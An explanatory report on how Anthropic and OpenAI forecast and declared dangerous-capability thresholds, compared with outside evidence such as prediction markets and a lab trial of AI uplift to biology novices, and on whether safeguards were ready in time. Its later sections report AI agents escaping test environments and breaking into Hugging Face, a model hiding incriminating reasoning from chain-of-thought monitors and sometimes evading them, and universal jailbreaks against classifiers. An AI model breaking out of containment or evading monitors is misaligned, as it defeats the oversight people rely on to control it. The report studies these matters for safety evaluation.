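Outsiders have also made numerical forecasts. In a small play-money prediction market, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, traders bet on when OpenAI would report High in AI self-improvement. Their forecasts are easier to score than any that OpenAI has published about its models. At one point they gave a 20% chance that it would happen before July 2026, 46% before 2028 and 72% before July 2030. It didn't happen before July 2026, which gives the first forecast a good Brier score of 0.04. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 78% on a test of fixing real bugs in the company's research experiments, still below the level that would suggest High.

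## Does a threshold declared reached mean the capability is there?

A developer's declaration that its model has reached a threshold doesn't by itself show that the model has the capability. Each developer writes its own thresholds, makes the forecasts, runs most of the tests and announces the results, so it can make a forecast come true by deciding to apply the safeguards. The best outside evidence on biology comes from a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory in summer 2025. Those who could use AI models completed the main tasks no more often than those who couldn't. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to tighten their safeguards that year, but the trial suggests that their models did not yet give typical novices the kind of help the thresholds describe. The outside evidence for OpenAI's later findings about hacking is much stronger.

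### How a forecast can bring about its own success

A forecast can be self-fulfilling even when the company making it is honest. A company that expects its models to reach a threshold starts building safeguards. Once they are ready, applying them to a borderline model takes little extra work, and leaving them off would be hard to defend if someone misused the model. So the company applies them, and the forecast appears to come true. Without the forecast, the same company might have had no safeguards ready and judged the same model to be below the threshold.

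Some decisions in 2025 fit this pattern. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology although its scores resembled o3's, and Anthropic decided to protect its next top model before it knew whether that model, Claude Opus 4, needed the protection. But models were also improving, so both forecasts might have come true anyway. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' decisions.

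The objection is weaker for Astra because whether the model broke into a browser is a matter of fact, even though OpenAI could choose how many successful attacks counted as "many".

### When traders tried to settle the question

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. One of its markets, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, ran until the end of 2025. Its creator would count an announcement only if Anthropic made it "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". In April 2025, traders put the chance at 72%.

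After Claude Opus 4 came out in May, the creator of the prediction market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* was ready to settle it the next morning unless someone objected. A trader objected, quoting Anthropic's statement that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed" the threshold. The creator agreed that Anthropic was hedging and leaned toward waiting for a final determination.

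Others read the same announcement differently. A similar market, Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, closed with a "yes" on May 23, the day after the release. The creator of a third market waited until November and then planned to count Claude Opus 4.5, because its system card seemed clearer. But in the sentence the creator cited from that card, Anthropic said only that it found ASL-3 *safeguards* appropriate. In February 2026, Anthropic still wrote that its models "potentially" met the threshold.

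Traders who knew all the published facts could still disagree about who had won, partly because all three markets relied on Anthropic's 2023 policy, in which ASL-3 described dangerous systems. By 2025, Anthropic used the term for a set of protections, so Claude Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model in the new sense but possibly not in the old one.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology. Active Site, a nonprofit formerly known as Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Google considered the trial's preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

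The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main laboratory methods. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 became available partway through the study.

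Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together modeled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants got safety training but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4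 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The main comparison is weak evidence by itself because so few people finished. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

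Anthropic had considered Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 in a written exercise too close to its limit of 2.8, which it had originally derived for real-world trials. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, even the top of the range, 2.62, was below that limit, and the best estimate was far below it. The comparison is rough because Active Site supplied the materials and equipment, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project.

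### Experts expected more

Like the developers, other forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results came out, to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks. The 77 included 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

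| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although the differences between the groups could be partly due to chance. This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI relied heavily on biology experts to judge what their models could do for a beginner. Someone with years of practice may forget how hard the basic work is. The companies' overestimate, if it was one, need not have come from self-interest, since people with no model to sell made the same mistake.

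After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026.

### Stronger results on paper

AI helps novices much more with work they can do at a computer. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio can sound larger than the change in the chance of success. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% would have succeeded with AI, and if only 5% had, about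 20% would have with AI.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Novices with AI beat those without it on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that experts also tried. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet group and concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. However, the models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

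UK AISI also reported more worrying results from its internal studies, in which novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between model use and success in growing cells. The two findings are hard to compare because UK AISI gave no success rates or comparison group results with its finding.

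Other laboratory trials have been very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten, in which the AI group did somewhat better. Both were too small to establish whether a model had reached a threshold.

### Was it clumsy hands or bad advice?

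A natural explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by practicing. Better models would help only slowly if novices lacked that knowledge, but the next generation could make a large difference if the problem was bad advice from the models.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out. In the DNA assembly task they looked at, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which needs no laboratory skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

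But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. On the new count, only 29 people began their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method. Since 12 succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, about twice what the original figures implied. If everyone who requested materials had started correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

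Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and respond better to poorly worded questions. Future trials with more advanced models could therefore find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult.

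### What this means for the declarations

The outside evidence does not confirm that Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 had reached its developer's biology threshold. The evidence is most relevant to Claude Opus 4, because participants could use that model throughout the trial. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and the researchers did not list ChatGPT agent among the models.

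The trial does not show that the models were safe either. Its participants were ordinary students working alone, while a threshold might concern the few most persistent people. An attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks and get better at using AI in that time. Still, if a threshold requires that a typical novice benefit substantially, the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of it. Later models may well have crossed it, but nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of them.

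For hacking, outside tests agree better with what OpenAI announced. UK AISI tested models released up to October 2025. On average, the best could complete half of its apprentice-level tasks, and one was the first to complete any expert-level task. But in a simulated attack on a network, models rarely got past the easiest of the first three stages. That fits OpenAI's judgment in late 2025 that its models were below High. By July 2026, when OpenAI said its models had reached High, UK AISI had seen GPT-5.6 Sol complete a whole simulated attack in most attempts.

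Evidence about how much AI helps human hackers is harder to match to a particular declaration. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 participants that the institute commissioned to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. The trial ended in January 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High, so its results could not show whether that model deserved the label.

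### The case for acting without proof

The best reply to the self-fulfilment objection is that the frameworks worked as they should. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous might apply safeguards to a harmless model, which wastes money and means some scientists get refusals, or leave them off a dangerous one, which could kill many people. Because the second mistake is so much worse, the company should apply safeguards even if it thinks the model is probably below the threshold.

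Waiting for better evidence is also impractical. A researcher behind the Active Site trial wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and they released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The researcher proposed running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use in between. If a good answer requires a trial like this, Anthropic could not have had one about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

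This reply justifies the safeguards, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were right about capability. Suppose a company applies safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. It could be right to act every time, even if up to nine in ten of those models were below the threshold. Counting each activation as a successful forecast could then overstate the company's accuracy. This is a bigger problem for OpenAI's biology forecasts than for Anthropic's first forecast, which was only about safeguards.

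### Which way would a developer lean?

A developer can benefit from declaring a threshold reached. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for treating ChatGPT agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk". The praise was reasonable, but it shows that a cautious rating can improve a company's reputation whether or not the model has the capability. Such a rating may also advertise the product as powerful. Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex left out the hedges in the system card, as one would expect if the company saw some benefit in the label.

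Declaring a threshold reached can also hurt a developer's business. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. A company in that position has a strong reason to find that its model falls just short of the threshold. Even when the safeguards are ready, they can block legitimate research and annoy customers.

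A company probably gains by staying below a threshold until it has built the required safeguards, after which declaring a crossing requires little further work. Several decisions fit this account. Anthropic and OpenAI applied their existing biology safeguards without proof that their models had reached the threshold. At the higher CBRN-4 threshold, where a crossing would have required a new level of protection, Anthropic loosened the cutoff in its virus-protocol trial and continued to rule out that its models had reached the threshold. Google switched to harder hacking challenges after Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all the old ones. Anthropic and Google gave sensible technical reasons for these changes, so the pattern does not prove bias.

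Two cases fit poorly with the idea that developers arrange for their own forecasts to succeed. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the company's highest hacking threshold after delaying parts of the model's development, though it could have kept describing the evidence as preliminary. Anthropic forecast that its models would soon reach AI R&D-4, but retired the threshold within weeks. If it had mainly wanted to look prescient, it would have kept the threshold and announced that a model had crossed it.

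### The argument over ASL-4

Changing a threshold can make it impossible to tell whether a developer kept its promise, as happened in a 2025 argument about Anthropic. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It later said it would no longer commit to defining tests one level ahead. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, critics in an online discussion accused the company of failing to define ASL-4.

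An Anthropic employee replied that this was false. The current policy specified two further thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. The company had tested Claude Opus 4 for both before release and found it had reached neither. A writer who had reported on the dropped promise accepted that the thresholds existed but pointed out that the protections were incomplete. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards and had left the details to a future update. AI R&D-4, despite its number, required only ASL-3 security.

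The employee was right about the thresholds and the tests, the main subjects of the 2023 promise. But Anthropic had promised to define them before training, and testing a finished model before release doesn't show that it did. It is also unclear when the deadline fell, because Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 was above the ASL-3 threshold. Someone could therefore argue that the company had not yet trained an ASL-3 model in the old sense. The traders on Manifold had faced the same problem.

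Another participant noticed that the descriptions of AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 closely matched the two parts of a single threshold in the October 2024 policy, which had required ASL-3 security. These were apparently the same capabilities with higher-numbered labels. A reader who went by the numbers alone could have thought that Anthropic's February 2026 forecast about AI R&D-4 concerned a higher level of protection than its models already had.

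### Weak tests and outside checks

Some critics of the developers' assessments agree with their conclusions. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought Claude Opus 4.5 was very likely below Anthropic's higher thresholds for biology and AI research, but he based this largely on evidence from outside the system card, such as METR's measurements and the model's similarity to earlier ones. He would have been much less sure with only the card.

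Greenblatt objected in particular to the staff survey on AI research. Anthropic would treat the model as below the threshold if most of those surveyed thought that it couldn't replace a junior researcher and that it made them less than three times as productive. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff thought it could replace one, that would be strong evidence of a real chance that it had crossed the threshold. In the next survey, on Claude Opus 4.6, 31% of the first answers suggested that the model had reached the threshold. That was a warning sign by Greenblatt's standard, though Anthropic's follow-up brought the count to zero.

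Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, did not expect Claude Opus 4.6 to be dangerous either. But in a comment quoted in the newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*, he said Anthropic was "marking their own homework" and worried that employees might feel social and professional pressure to agree. Peter Wildeford added that outside testers had too little time to do meaningful work.

In a framework published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) went further than its own policy and proposed that governments legally require frontier developers to bring in external evaluators and disclose their results. This would weaken the self-fulfilment objection only if the evaluators had enough time and access to reach their own conclusion, and if the developer had fixed the wording of the threshold before the evaluation started.

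## Did the forecasts get safeguards ready in time?

Anthropic and OpenAI both had their main biology safeguards in place when they first needed them in 2025. But both had started building them months before their first public forecasts, so only part of their preparation time came after the forecasts. OpenAI seems to have published no forecast for Astra. It released the model 27 days after saying it could not rule out Critical hacking capability, and it limited what most users could do with it. OpenAI added many of the new protections for its own work on Astra only after it had a version of the model to test.

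### Anthropic started at least four months before its forecast

On October 15, 2024, 132 days before it made its forecast, Anthropic published a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards and wrote that its teams were already building them. It planned to vet customers who needed looser limits, screen requests and answers in real time, review conversations more thoroughly afterward, and quickly fix any weaknesses it found. Many of the planned security measures were already in use.

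The classifiers that screen requests and answers needed the most research. They have to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around a model's protections. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because it expected a novice making a weapon to need a model's help dozens of times over weeks or months.

Sharma and colleagues published the main research on these classifiers in January 2025, about a month before the forecast. Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack an early version. In more than 3,000 hours, none found a universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic later held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four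 did so on all eight, after about 50 hours on average.

Anthropic used the time between February and May to test the new classifiers before releasing the model they were meant for. It put them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need them, and ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report weaknesses. The bounty and other tests found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had fixes for all of them. It also greatly reduced how often the classifiers blocked harmless requests.

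By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just above the bottom of the range it had estimated. But it called its limits on how fast data could leave its secure systems "preliminary", and it still wanted to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls.

The classifiers had also changed since the large public challenge. The launch version covered only biological weapons, whereas the challenge had been about chemical weapons. Anthropic had also made the classifiers smaller and tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. It acknowledged that they might be easier to get around than the challenge results implied. Anthropic had tested the newer classifiers too, but its largest tests were of earlier versions.

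Whether these safeguards met the ASL-3 standard depends on how strictly the standard is read. Anthropic's policy required them to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and admitted that a stricter reading would require them on every route. Its reading is sensible, since no filter stops everything, but it leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own safeguards are ready.

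### A late change to the security standard

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3's protections against theft of model weights. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded from the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a foreign government's control. The new version excluded all insiders under a state's control and all "sophisticated" ones, which Anthropic defined as those who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still had to protect the weights from other employees, criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies.

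Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It said the few employees able to steal the weights would add little to that risk. For AI research, its main worry was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

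A critic who pointed out the change the day after the release doubted that it was minor. Outsiders didn't know how many employees had this kind of access, and it could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff from stealing the weights may not be able to stop criminals either. Someone who stole a model for commercial reasons might also let it spread, which could give many people the unprotected access that Anthropic feared. A less careful developer would also have reason to steal a model that could do a junior researcher's job. People later disagreed about whether the exclusion also covered employees of the cloud companies whose data centers hold Anthropic's models.

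The timing also made the critic suspect that Anthropic had briefly broken its own policy. If Anthropic found before May 14 that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and it did not yet meet the old standard, it needed interim measures that were just as strong. The critic accepted that it may have had them. When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it listed protection against "more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it would keep improving, which fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it.

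Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for biology, and even the critic thought somewhat weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was not a big problem in itself. But seven months after publishing its security plan, Anthropic made the target easier to meet instead of showing that it had met the original one, which counts against the claim that the forecast got the safeguards ready in time.

### OpenAI had early versions running before its June forecast

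On June 18, 2025, OpenAI forecast that upcoming models would reach High in biology, and it also described its safeguards. The table compares those safeguards with the ones it reported for ChatGPT agent 29 days later.

| Purpose | Status in the June post | With ChatGPT agent in July |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model itself refuse | Existing practice: refuse harmful requests and keep answers to dual-use ones general | The same, using a new classification of dangerous biology |
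| Block unsafe answers | Monitors already running on all products with frontier models | A fast filter picks out biology, and a reasoning model then judges the content |
| Stop repeat attempts | Already in use: automated and human review, suspensions, reports to police in extreme cases | The same, plus measures against banned users who return |
| Find weaknesses | Expert attackers at work | More expert testing, a public bug bounty and a process for fast repairs |
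| Protect the weights | Access limits and monitoring in use | Extra controls against theft of a version without safety training |
| Give vetted scientists fuller access | In development | Still in development |

Most of these safeguards already existed in some form. OpenAI wrote in June that it had rolled out "initial versions" of the whole plan on models such as o3, which it rated below High. In July, it said the work built on more than a year of effort, so the work must have begun at least seven months before the company's first biology forecast in February 2025.

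OpenAI had improved the safeguards by the time it released ChatGPT agent. On the hardest prompts from testers with relevant PhDs, ChatGPT agent responded safely 88% of the time, up from 78% for o4-mini. In a deliberately hard test, the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the content it should have caught. Neither layer was reliable alone, but an attacker had to get past both without being banned.

Through its long preparation, OpenAI also found a danger that its threshold didn't cover. The outside experts who helped it analyze possible attacks worried about attackers who were already experts, as well as novices. OpenAI added protections against this danger before the launch.

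OpenAI's staff could have done all of this from a private forecast. Publishing one mainly helps people outside the company, such as health agencies and firms that sell synthetic DNA. OpenAI's June post announced a July meeting on biodefense with government researchers and nonprofits, and called for better screening of DNA orders. There was time to hold the meeting, but DNA sellers probably couldn't change how they screen customers in a month.

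### Astra: safeguards for users and safeguards for development

OpenAI began to tighten its internal controls because of an accident. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents had escaped from OpenAI's test environments at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time, which it was not using in its own tests, would have prevented the break-in.

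On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These covered isolated test environments, limits on network access, better protection of the weights, and monitoring that could interrupt risky actions. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls but held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the main run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

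Two days later OpenAI released Astra with restrictions. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Android Central reported that other users could do defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but that OpenAI blocked them from creating exploits. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, linked this caution to the Hugging Face break-in.

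OpenAI had more than 27 days to prepare the safeguards for users because it had been strengthening them with every launch since February, when it first treated a model as High in hacking. Its preparation for High also helped with Critical. In a test that used jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the new safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at first than it ultimately wanted. A company that is short of time can block too much and loosen the limits later, which is inconvenient for users but reasonably safe.

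That solution doesn't work for development. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed because, even before release, someone could steal the weights or the model could attack other systems without permission. By the time OpenAI's tests pointed to Critical, it had already trained a version of Astra, stored its weights and used it on math problems. Stricter controls could protect only what happened after that, so they came too late for the weeks or months when the model was already in use.

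OpenAI's rule for models that it *forecasts* will reach Critical is meant to solve this problem. But some of its work on Astra still fell short of the new security requirements on August 7, which suggests that full protections were not in place. OpenAI arguably kept its promise to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, because it adopted new requirements before restarting the large training run. Outsiders can't tell whether the smaller-scale work in the meantime was equally well protected.

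OpenAI's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, also have a weakness that more time might not have fixed. OpenAI found that Astra could control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But Astra also seemed to need less monitoring. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never tried to get into off-limits systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried 56% of the time.

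### How much notice would have been enough?

In all three cases, the public notice was shorter than the time the company took to build the safeguards for users. The table counts days up to each model's release. The building times are minimums because the companies did not say exactly when they started.

| Case | Public notice | Time spent on the safeguards | Unfinished at release |
|---|---|---|---|
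| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025) | 87 days | At least 219 days | Some security controls |
| OpenAI, High in biology (2025) | 142 days from the first forecast, 29 from the last | More than a year | Fuller access for vetted scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical in hacking (2026) | 27 days from "cannot rule out" | At least 210 days for limits on users; much less for many internal controls | Wider access for defenders; some training still on hold |

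A company that waited for its own public forecast before starting work on safeguards would have been months late each time. The forecasts were more useful as a signal to finish that work. For example, Anthropic's decision to protect its next top model gave its teams a deadline. Judging by these cases, a forecast would have to come at least seven months before release to be useful as a signal to start. If the safeguards must protect the model during development, the forecast would have to come before the company trains it.

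Developers may need much more than three months' notice of higher thresholds. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it had built the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost, but that those for later levels might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".
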